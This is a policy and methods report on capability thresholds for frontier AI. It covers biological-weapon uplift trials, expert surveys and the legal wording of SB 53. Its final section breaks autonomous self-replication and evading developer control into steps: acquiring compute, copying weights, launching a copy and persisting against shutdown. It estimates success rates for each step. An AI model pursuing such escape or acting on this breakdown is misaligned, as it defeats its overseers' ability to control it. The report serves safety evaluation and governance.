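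The Act also doesn't specify who receives the assistance. This choice can decide the result, because a complete beginner may be unable to use good advice and a professional may not need it. For biology, Gupta and colleagues recruited people who had passed at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject. Anthropic's lower threshold concerns people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science or engineering degree. A biology graduate therefore fits Anthropic's definition but is too qualified for the study by Gupta and colleagues.

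The harm scenario needs a size and an end point. The Act's figure is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, while Gupta and colleagues used scenarios with at least 100 casualties, which leaves out some attacks that the Act covers. Because the Act says "creation or release", expert-level help with either one is enough, whereas Anthropic's lower threshold requires help both to create or obtain a weapon and to deploy it.

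The public-information exclusion largely determines the baseline. Uplift fits the exclusion best because it measures how much better people do a task with the model than with the resources they would otherwise have. Since the exclusion does not treat foundation models as public sources, the comparison group should have no chatbot, not even an old or free one. If evaluators gave that group last year's model, they would measure only a year's improvement, and a developer could release a series of increasingly dangerous models without any of them showing much uplift.

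This baseline is hard to apply. Ordinary search engines now display AI-written answers, so evaluators have to block those answers or accept a contaminated comparison. It is also unclear whether the exclusion covers web pages generated with a foundation model. The baseline also changes over time. If a scientist publishes a detailed manual next year, the measured uplift will fall even though the model has not changed.

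Evaluators could then write a definition like the following. They recruit adults with one college biology course and no biology degree, and randomly assign them to work with either the model or the internet without AI tools. Everyone gets the same time to solve harmless laboratory-planning problems that require the same kind of judgement as the step in question. Biologists with PhDs mark the answers from 0 to 10 without knowing who had the model. Evaluators rule the capability out if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups lies below one point. Otherwise, the developer applies the stronger safeguards in its framework.

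An opponent would probably attack the one-point margin first. Nothing in the statute supports one point rather than half a point or two. The evaluators could at least tie the margin to a real difference in skill, for example by having the same biologists mark answers from students and from working scientists.

### How can one model get opposite verdicts?

Gupta and colleagues applied more than one definition to the same model. They divided participants into three groups. One wrote attack plans using only public tools, another did the same but later revised its plans with the model's help, and the third had the model from the start. This design separates help in creating a plan from help in improving one. Specialists then graded the plans without knowing which group each came from.

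The model's assistance sometimes earned ratings equivalent to an expert's instruction, and this happened across the weapon types. But the study confirmed a material improvement over public tools only for radiological weapons. For a biological weapon, then, the model could cross a threshold based on the quality of its instructions without crossing one based on uplift. (An unconfirmed improvement is not proof that there was none.)

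SB 53 offers support for both definitions. An attorney general could argue that "providing expert-level assistance" describes what the model supplies, so the quality of its instructions determines whether the threshold is met. The developer could reply that only uplift counts, because the Act excludes public information and requires a material contribution to the harm. If a framework doesn't specify which definition applies, the developer can pick one after seeing the results.

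The choice of cutoff can also change the result. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by the AI security company Irregular, describes one way to turn many scores into a single level. Evaluators group tasks by difficulty, plot the model's success rate at each difficulty and find where the curve drops below a rate they chose beforehand, such as 10%. Suppose a model solves 90% of easy tasks, 45% of medium ones, 12% of hard ones and 2% of the hardest. Its level is "hard" with a 10% cutoff but "easy" with a 50% cutoff. Irregular accepts that a single number loses information but argues that decisions often need one.

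A low cutoff makes sense if an attacker can try many times and check each attempt, as is often possible with software. A higher one makes more sense if each failure is expensive or likely to attract the police.

An average score can also hide the few people who succeed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the company's policy, points out that OpenAI's biological threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. If 100,000 novices tried, 0.01% would be ten people. Their success would barely change the average, but ten people with biological weapons would be a catastrophe.

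### What thresholds do the leading companies use?

Twelve companies had published frontier AI frameworks by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and nine of those frameworks contained capability thresholds. The comparison below covers thresholds for giving relatively unskilled people help with biological weapons. Anthropic's wording comes from July 2026, OpenAI's from April 2025 and Google DeepMind's from September 2025.

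| Developer | Who gets the help | What the help makes possible | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with basic technical backgrounds | Creating or obtaining, and deploying, a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage | None stated for this threshold |
| OpenAI ("High") | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Creating a known biological or chemical threat | Tools available in 2021 |
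| Google DeepMind | People or groups with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm at severe scale in reference scenarios | No generative AI |

A model that helped a graduate make a known agent, but not spread it, could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Anthropic's. Google DeepMind's wording refers to expected harm, so its evaluators also need to estimate how many people would try and how often they would succeed.

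OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline does not rise as AI tools improve, but evaluators cannot recreate the internet of that year or make participants forget what they have learned since. Anthropic's higher threshold, for novel weapons, uses a later baseline, a world with no AI models better than those of 2023.

These definitions keep changing. Anthropic began with evaluations specified in advance, then replaced them in October 2024 with a general duty to show that a model was far enough from each threshold. It said that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. The same revision removed a required sixfold buffer between tested models and the threshold, because Anthropic considered the science too immature to set its size. Anthropic also turned a threshold for autonomous replication into a checkpoint that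 leads to more testing, because it had decided that the abilities described in the threshold did not justify the stronger safeguards.

Anthropic's weapons thresholds covered radiological and nuclear weapons until at least May 2025. The current thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons, and there is no explanation for the omission in the policy's change log. In May 2026, Anthropic reworded the threshold for novel weapons to better fit the danger it had in mind. In July, it revised the threshold for automated AI research again and acknowledged that this threshold had been hard to make measurable.

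Anthropic has changed its promises as well as its definitions. The think tank GovAI recounts in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the original policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it cannot promise to follow alone. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

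Evaluators preparing for a legal dispute also have to check which document contains the relevant promise. Anthropic describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as voluntary and handles SB 53's definitions in a separate compliance framework. SB 53 covers radiological and nuclear weapons whether or not the voluntary policy does.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) may change too. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version was under way. Google DeepMind's main recent change was to add thresholds. The company had said it was sharpening its "critical" levels to focus on the most serious threats (Google DeepMind, 2025). Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) then introduced lower "tracked" levels for significant risks that appear earlier, including those from biological weapons. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety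 Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls the new levels an improvement but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with little external accountability.

Changing a threshold can be a sensible response to better evidence. California allows it if the developer publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. But when a developer raises a threshold shortly before releasing a model that would have crossed the old one, an opponent will reasonably ask whether the evidence or the planned release prompted the change.

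### Ruling a capability out and ruling it in

For a rule-out test, evaluators choose a task that any model with the capability should be able to do. If the model fails despite good elicitation, they can infer that it lacks the capability. If it succeeds, they have learned little, because the real task is harder. A virology quiz is one such test. A model that does not know basic virology cannot give expert-level help, but many people who know virology could not make a weapon.

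A rule-in test uses a task so close to the real one that success is strong evidence of the capability. Failure is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the capability, since something peculiar to that task may have caused it. For hacking, one such test is whether the model can gain control of a realistic, well-defended practice network without human help.

OpenAI's assessments of its models' cyber capabilities produced all three possible results in 2026. The company's "Critical" threshold requires a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or to devise and carry out new kinds of attack given only a high-level goal. OpenAI ruled this out for GPT-5.6. In the company's tests, the model's strongest versions found vulnerabilities and parts of exploits but could not carry out complete attacks by themselves.

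On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could no longer rule out the capability for its next model, Astra. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, after more evaluations, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold.

So the middle result had practical consequences before anyone had established the capability. OpenAI had done something similar when it released ChatGPT agent in 2025. It had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but as a precaution it treated the model as "High" in biology.

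That approach becomes more important once models saturate the rule-out tests, scoring so close to the top that the tests no longer separate safe models from dangerous ones. A saturated test no longer supports the claim that a model lacks the capability, but it doesn't show that the model has it. Anthropic (2026) reported this problem in February with its threshold for automated AI research. The company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that confident rule-outs were getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it wanted. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model rather than rely on that judgement alone.

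Evaluators can also report how a model's capabilities have changed from those of earlier models. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested a later OpenAI model before its release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) described mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct step up in biological capabilities. This comparison is useful to a developer that already has safeguards suited to the earlier models. It does not establish that the new model is below a threshold, because any doubt about whether the earlier models were below it also applies to the new one.

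Harder tests are another option, though they often test for a higher threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists separate evaluations for "High" and "Critical" biological capabilities. Both GPT-6.2 models are rated "High" in biology, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported, so the remaining question is whether they have reached "Critical".

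In court, the statement "we cannot rule it out" would undermine a developer's public claim that its model lacks a capability, but it would not prove an attorney general's claim that the model has it.

Google DeepMind uses "alert thresholds" to act before a model reaches a critical level. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company assesses how close it is to the critical level and prepares a response. If the company finds that the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, the response may include moving the alert threshold. That is reasonable if the alert came too early, but the developer would need a record of why it moved the threshold.

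### What do experts want from a threshold?

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) is the largest survey on this question. Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD and Oxford conducted it in September and October 2024. Of the 379 experts they invited, 166 took part. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

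Participants agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (average 1.56) and that conflicts of interest can affect how people set them (1.54). They firmly rejected letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43) and were less opposed to letting governments do so alone (−0.42). They preferred panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and people affected by the risks (1.08). Under SB 53, each large developer defines its own thresholds, which is close to the option participants liked least.

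Respondents were less sure that thresholds should be quantitative, or at least expressed as ranges. Agreement averaged only 0.62, and about a third neither agreed nor disagreed. They favoured basing capability thresholds on threat models (1.05), which are accounts of how harm could come about, over basing them on human uplift studies (0.61). They also agreed that the limits of current evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set and apply (1.21).

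The survey did not directly ask whether thresholds are a good idea, and Schuett and colleagues warn that its questions may have suggested they are. It also predates the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Its results on who should set thresholds are probably less outdated than its results on what evaluations can do.

### Should legal duties depend on capability at all?

Some participants in that study doubted that thresholds suit advanced AI because of the methodological problems. A company facing a $1 million penalty should be able to find out whether it has a duty, and a court should be able to check. Capability is therefore a poor basis for the duty if careful researchers can reach different conclusions about the same model. Google DeepMind expects its assessments to involve some subjective analysis. Capability triggers can also put diligent developers at a disadvantage, because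 a developer that tests thoroughly may find dangerous abilities that a competitor's poor testing would miss, and so take on more duties.

The law could rely on computing power instead, which is easier to check. But it is a crude proxy for danger, because more efficient methods let smaller training runs produce stronger models, and some large models may pose little risk. Experts in the survey agreed that computing power should not by itself determine whether a risk is unacceptable (1.20), and moderately supported using it to choose systems for closer scrutiny (0.68). Private-sector participants leaned slightly against this second use (−0.17), while the others supported it (0.79).

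Company size, measured by revenue, is even easier to check, and a size rule spares small firms the cost of compliance. But revenue depends on how well a company sells its products, so a laboratory with a dangerous model and no customers would be exempt.

Process duties, such as SB 53's duty to follow a published framework, avoid much of the argument about capability, but a company can comply fully and still release a dangerous model. The law must also distinguish serious tests from empty ones, which is difficult without specifying what a test should detect.

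Liability needs no threshold in advance, because a court considers what happened and orders the responsible company to pay. It also gives companies a reason to look for dangers that no legislator thought of. But victims are compensated only after the harm, and they have to prove that the model caused it. No company could pay for the damage from a pandemic, so liability gives companies too little reason to prevent one. An insurer that agreed to cover part of the loss would probably want capability tests before setting a premium.

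The best reply to the objection is that these rules serve different purposes. Lawmakers can use computing power and revenue to determine which companies must test their models, but a company cannot use those measures to decide whether to strengthen its defences against biological misuse or against hacking. Experts in the survey supported having several types of threshold for different purposes (1.13), and the state laws already combine several of these approaches. Courts also apply vague standards such as "reasonable care" every day, and the burden of proof determines the outcome when the evidence leaves a case in doubt.

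That reply works better for precautions than for punishment. Extra monitoring based on a wrong result costs the developer money, but a penalty based on one is unjust. A legislature could therefore require safeguards whenever a developer cannot rule out a capability with an adequate test, and reserve penalties for developers that skip the test or ignore its result. A court would still have to decide what makes a test adequate, but not exactly how dangerous the model was.

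## How is help with biological weapons measured?

Evaluators measure help with biological weapons through proxy tasks, which are harmless but require some of the same knowledge or skill as weapons work. They use four main kinds of evidence, listed here in order of increasing cost and strength.

| Evidence | What evaluators do | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Question set | Mark a model's answers and compare them with experts' answers | Whether a person could use the answers |
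| Expert red-teaming | Ask specialists to plan an attack with the model and rate its help | A comparison group; physical work |
| Written planning trial | Compare plans by people who have the model and people who don't | Whether anyone could carry out the plan |
| Randomised laboratory trial | Compare the two groups' success at harmless hands-on work | Obtaining materials, equipping a laboratory, making an actual weapon |

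### Question sets and expert ratings

The best-known question set is the Virology Capabilities Test, by SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. It covers practical laboratory problems, such as why an experiment failed, but no explicitly hazardous material, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties.

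The virologists averaged only 22.1%, partly because the marking is strict. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) explains that each question of this type has four to ten statements, and the person or model must pick out every true one. If every question had five statements and mistakes were independent, someone who judged 74% of the statements correctly would get 22% of the questions right, and someone who judged 90% correctly would get 59%. Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic tested in September 2026, scored 58%. It is clearly better at this than the average virologist, but by less than the two scores suggest.

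Anthropic counts any score at or above the experts' average as notable, and its leading models easily exceed that average, so the test can no longer rule out the capability. The test also doesn't rank recent models reliably. When Anthropic updated its software for running the test, Claude Opus 5 fell from 59% to 55% and Claude Mythos 5 rose from 56% to 59%, which reversed their order. Scores from different developers may not cover the same questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* result, for example, covers only the 107 questions, out of 279, that need no images.

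A test that is easy to run may also measure the wrong thing. Anthropic intends to retire another SecureBio test, on DNA design, because it doubts that a good score means a design would work in biology. The automatic marking may pass designs that would fail and reject some that might work.

Red-teaming covers more of the path to a weapon. In April 2026, Anthropic had more than a dozen specialists try to plan a catastrophic attack with Claude Mythos Preview and rate its help from 0 to 4. A 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time, a 3 means its help is comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 means it offers rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert could give. The median rating was 2. Two biologists gave a 3 and nobody gave a 4. In September, the biologists' median rating for Mythos 5.1 was also 2.

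These ratings are personal judgements. Of three chemists who rated Mythos 5.1, two compared it to a knowledgeable expert and the third gave it 0. Several of the April reviewers thought the model helped most where the user knew least, but one warned that people may not notice errors outside their own field. Without a comparison group, each expert also has to guess how far they would have got alone.

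### Written planning trials

RAND and OpenAI published early planning studies in 2024. RAND's study of 36 people found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without a chatbot. OpenAI recruited 50 biology experts and 50 students. The average accuracy of answers was 0.88 points out of ten higher for experts with GPT-4 than without it, and 0.25 points higher for students, but neither difference was statistically significant. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because they tested much weaker models than today's.

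Anthropic's 2025 trial had more practical effect. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes groups of eight to ten people who had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The comparison group had basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Gupta and colleagues report that people with Claude Opus 4 did 2.53 times as well as the comparison group, and people with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 did 1.70 times as well. Groups of that size can't establish a ratio with any precision. Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the safety report that accompanied the models, concluded from this and other tests that the company could not rule out dangerous uplift from Opus 4. Anthropic therefore released the model under its stronger safeguards, AI Safety Level 3.

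Zhang and colleagues tested 57 biology novices on eight sets of written and computer tasks, and gave them up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had an expert baseline. Only ten people did the multiple-choice and short written tasks, and each of them switched between the two conditions. Participants also knew whether they had a model.

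In Anthropic's April 2026 trial, biologists with PhDs spent up to 16 hours writing a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult virology task. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail. Anthropic had defined a notable result as an average below 1.8 failures. The 12 people with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, compared with 6.6 for ten people with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Their protocols were significantly better than those of six people who had only the internet, but even the best contained two critical failures. So the model improved the plans without making any of them workable. (A plan with two fatal mistakes is still more dangerous than one with ten, because someone may find and correct two.)

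Anthropic has also tested whether a model can replace rare specialists, using the beneficial problem of protecting a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. In June, Anthropic reported that two of three teams of general biologists with Mythos 5 beat all three teams that included plant-disease specialists. In September, the specialist teams did slightly better with Mythos 5.1, although graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Each test had only five or six teams, so one talented person could have produced either result.

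The November exercise for Claude Mythos 5.2 was larger, with 16 participants in each of two scenarios. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card's finding that no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model remains below the company's higher weapons threshold, but asks what score would have crossed it. The complaint is fair, because the scores can't confirm Anthropic's decision unless someone specified beforehand which scores would reverse it.

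Government institutes have published less. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that leading models had overtaken PhD-level scientists at answering troubleshooting questions. US government scientists ran a hands-on pilot with ten colleagues who had no laboratory experience. Those with a model did somewhat better than those without, but the difference was not significant.

### The 2025 laboratory trial

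The strongest public evidence comes from a trial by the research group Active Site, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Over eight weeks, 153 people with very little laboratory experience attempted five harmless tasks that together stood in for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions, with no human help and no instructions beyond the goals.

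The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups, so any difference in results should come only from chance or access to the models. One group could use the internet with all known AI tools blocked, including AI summaries in search results, which is close to the baseline that SB 53's public-information exclusion suggests. The other group also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous requests. The researchers registered their main measure in advance, and staff assessed samples without knowing which group had produced them. The researchers lowered the pass mark for one task after the study ended, but before they knew who was in which group.

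The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with access to models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%), so the models made no detectable difference.

Other results were more favourable to the models. People with models had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, including growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), and reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps more often than people without them. Pooling all the tasks in a statistical model gave an estimated 1.42-fold effect on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and about an 86% probability of some improvement. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the measure they had registered.

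### Why do written tests and laboratory trials disagree?

The two studies partly measure different things. Zhang and colleagues counted correct answers, while Hong and colleagues counted people who finished a long series of physical tasks. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) advises against comparing uplift estimates from such different designs and recommends reporting results separately for each kind of user and each stage of the work.

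Novices may also use a model badly. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language and include the relevant facts. A novice in a laboratory may not know which facts matter or notice that an answer is wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat novices who had the same models to help them. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have closed the gap.

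The familiar explanation is tacit knowledge, practical skill that people gain by doing and can't easily learn from text. This fits the trial, in which both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue against relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They and their co-authors, SecureBio scientists with about 60 years of laboratory experience between them, say that the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational skills.

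A reanalysis of the trial suggests that bad advice was also to blame. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how SecureBio and RAND examined participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. One task began with a design step that people could do entirely on a computer. Of the 60 people who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having chosen correctly. But many of them had requested several options, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 began the practical work with a design that could succeed, and 12 of those completed the task.

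That is a success rate of 41% for the hands-on part, compared with the 21% implied by the original count of 56. The 29 may have been more careful and also better in the laboratory, so 41% is probably too high for beginners in general. The difference still matters for any forecast, because better models would help little if poor manual skill were the only obstacle, but a newer model can correct a wrong design. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of these mistakes and coped better with badly written questions.

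### How many people does a trial need?

Suppose that 5% of beginners succeed without a model and 10% succeed with one. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which statisticians call 80% power. The approximate number of people needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% power. The middle term reflects how much the number of successes varies by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a small effect requires a very large trial. A rise from 5% to 7.5%, for example, would require nearly 1,500 people in each group.

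| Trial | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, published 2024 | 36 people | No significant difference in plans |
| OpenAI, published 2024 | 100 people | Small gains, not significant |
| Anthropic, 2025 planning trial | Groups of 8 to 10 | 2.53 and 1.70 times the comparison group |
| Anthropic, April 2026 protocol trial | Human groups of 6 to 12 | Better protocols, none complete |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 people | 4.16 times as accurate |
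| Gupta and colleagues | 527 teams in three groups | Below the study's threshold overall |
| Hong and colleagues | 76 and 77 people | 6.6% and 5.2% completed the core tasks |

The planning trials need fewer people because graders give points rather than a pass or a fail. Even so, a trial with ten people per group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference is at least about 1.25 standard deviations, which is very large.

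By the same formula, a laboratory trial with 77 people in each group would detect a rise from 5% to 10% only about one time in five. Hong and colleagues had planned for a much bigger effect, from 18.8% to 40.4%, for which about 75 people in each group would have been enough. Beginners found the core tasks far harder than the researchers or outside forecasters had expected. Using the observed success rate and somewhat different assumptions, Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% power to detect a tripling.

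"No significant difference" therefore doesn't prove "no uplift". A trial with two people in each group could never find a significant difference by the standard exact test, even if everyone with the model succeeded and everyone without it failed. The confidence interval is more informative. Hong and colleagues' 95% interval for completing the core tasks runs from 0.24 to 2.62 times the comparison group's rate, so their results are compatible with a model that cuts success by about three quarters and with one that more than doubles it.

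These results are hard to reconcile with a fivefold increase, though. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial of this kind with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Based on this trial, the mid-2025 models would have met a regulatory limit of fivefold uplift for novices, but not a twofold limit. A developer that wants to rely on such a trial should choose the limit first and then recruit enough people to bring the whole interval below it.

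The trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR. At the same cost per person, a trial with 430 people in each group would cost nearly $11 million. The largest developers could afford that, and METR thinks finding capable staff is a bigger obstacle than money.

### Which evidence do the legal words call for?

If a court reads "expert-level assistance" in SB 53 as describing the quality of the model's help, question sets and expert ratings are directly relevant. Two biologists gave Mythos Preview a 3 on Anthropic's scale, which means "expert-level, operationally specific guidance". But the median rating was lower, and the Act doesn't specify whether a minority of experts is enough. If the court decides that only uplift counts, a comparison between people with and without the model is better evidence.

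The EU Code of Practice describes the risk differently, and includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for malicious actors. Showing that a barrier is lower requires knowing how high it was before, which calls for an uplift trial. The type of trial depends on the barrier. A written trial is good evidence about planning, but a laboratory trial is much better if a beginner's main difficulty is the physical work.

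Neither phrase applies only to novices. The public laboratory trials have all tested beginners, but Anthropic's 2026 planning trials suggest that trained people also benefit from AI help. A null result for novices is weak evidence about a graduate student who already has the manual skills and needs specialist advice.

### Can a trial keep up with new models?

Active Site's participants finished in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. METR counted four new leading models during the trial. Rodriguez and colleagues' reanalysis appeared on 6 November 2026, three days before the release announced in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). By then the trial's original models were well over a year old. A court assessing Mythos 5.2 would have no laboratory trial of that model to consult.

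Developers face a smaller version of this problem in their own tests. Anthropic generally runs red-teaming and uplift trials on an earlier "helpful-only" version of a model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. For Mythos 5, it expected this version to be about as capable as the final model but did not compare the two directly. It may also skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because it considers the trials unlikely to change its assessment.

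METR proposes scheduling trials independently of model releases. Researchers would run a large trial perhaps twice a year, or recruit continuously and give new participants the newest models, while developers would still run quick tests before each release. This works only if a developer can tighten safeguards after a bad trial result, which is possible for a model that stays on its own servers but not for one whose weights have been publicly available.

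The trials would also show which quick tests predict uplift in the laboratory. If models with higher scores on a question set consistently produced more uplift, evaluators could use the score as a validated proxy. One large trial can't establish that relationship, particularly since its participants could switch freely between models. Trials every six months would take two years to produce five data points, and the question set would have to be hard enough to distinguish models throughout that time.

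Evaluators could run a quicker check using old transcripts. They could ask each new model the questions that real novices asked in 2025 and count the harmful mistakes in its advice. This would show within days whether the advice had improved, but not whether a beginner could follow it.

METR also advises developers to build safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed. Anthropic already applies its protections this way. In September it said it was difficult to be fully confident whether Mythos 5.1 had crossed the company's lower weapons threshold, and it treated the model as if it had.

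## How are autonomous replication, loss of control and persuasion measured?

The biology trials measure how far a person gets with a model's help. In tests of autonomous replication and loss of control, the model acts by itself, and evaluators check what it achieved and whether anyone had asked it to do so. In tests of persuasion, the model tries to persuade human participants.

### Splitting replication into parts

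A model replicates autonomously if, without human help, it sets up a working copy of itself on computers that its developer does not control. The three state laws do not mention replication, so under them it matters mainly as one way of "evading the control" of a developer or user. The EU AI Act's recitals list it among the possible risks of general-purpose models.

Evaluators divide autonomous replication into component abilities and test a harmless stand-in for each, because letting a model attempt the whole act on the open internet would be unsafe.

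| Component | A harmless stand-in | What the stand-in leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining resources | Paying for computing time on a mock service | Identity checks and fraud detection |
| Obtaining a copy of the model | Copying a dummy file inside a practice network | The developer's real security |
| Setting the copy running | Installing a small open model on a fresh machine | The size and cost of a leading model |
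| Persisting | Keeping a program alive through a restart | People who are looking for it and want to shut it down |

A model that passes every row might still be unable to replicate. Evaluators prepare the starting point for each component, but a model replicating on its own has to start each step from whatever state it left behind in the last one. An average score can also hide a missing component. A model that scores 100%, 100%, 40% and 0% on the four components averages 60%, but it cannot replicate because it never completes the fourth.

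Even a model that scores 60% on every part could be close to replicating or far from it, depending on how often it can retry. If the steps are independent, its chance of completing all four is about 13% (0.6⁴) with one attempt at each step and about 77% with three. The higher figure is more realistic where a failure has no consequences and goes unnoticed, as when a program fails to install, and the lower one where a failure alerts someone.

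The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published the RepliBench benchmark in 2025 to detect these abilities as they emerge. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, success rates on the institute's self-replication evaluations rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The tasks are simplified versions of replication, and AISI withholds the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether models succeed at similar rates across all components of replication or always fail one of them. The figures cover models released up to October 2025, and newer models are much better at long technical tasks.

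Developers have been reluctant to attach safeguards to replication alone. Anthropic turned its replication threshold into a checkpoint for further testing. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 listed autonomous replication as a research category, which the company studies without the formal thresholds it applies to biology or hacking. But signatories of the EU Code must define measurable tiers for loss of control, and replication tests are an obvious way to do that.

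### What a time horizon adds

Evaluators also measure, more generally, how long and difficult a job a model can finish alone. The evaluation organisation METR expresses this as a time horizon and explains its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Skilled professionals attempt each task, and METR usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results to predict the model's chance of success at each length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

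One way to write such a curve is:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a skilled human, h is the model's 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose b is 1 and an expert would need ten hours to set up a working copy of a model. A model with a one-hour horizon would then succeed about 9% of the time, and one with a 27-hour horizon about 73% of the time.

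The leading models had a horizon of about one hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. In early 2025, a developer could reasonably have argued that its model could not replicate because it could not sustain a job of that length, but developers of the best models can no longer make that argument.

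A long time horizon doesn't establish that a model can replicate autonomously, though. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic marking. Obtaining money or passing an identity check is a different kind of task, and no one in METR's tests is trying to find the model and switch it off. METR has also found that models do worse on messier tasks.

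A 50% time horizon of 27 hours refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. Models are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A model's chance of success can also differ widely between tasks of that length. On tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts at replication would therefore help if it were among the tasks on which a model has mixed results, but not if it were among those the model always fails.

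High reliability is further away than the headline suggests. With the same curve, a model with a 27-hour horizon would have an 80% horizon of under seven hours and a 99% horizon of about 16 minutes. (METR does not report 99% horizons, because measuring one would need many more tasks, most of them very short.)

Statisticians have found the trend more robust than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

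The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks lasting from two to 30 minutes were about equally hard for the models. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A company that defined its safety margin as "a tenfold shorter horizon" would get much less protection from it in the first range than in the second.

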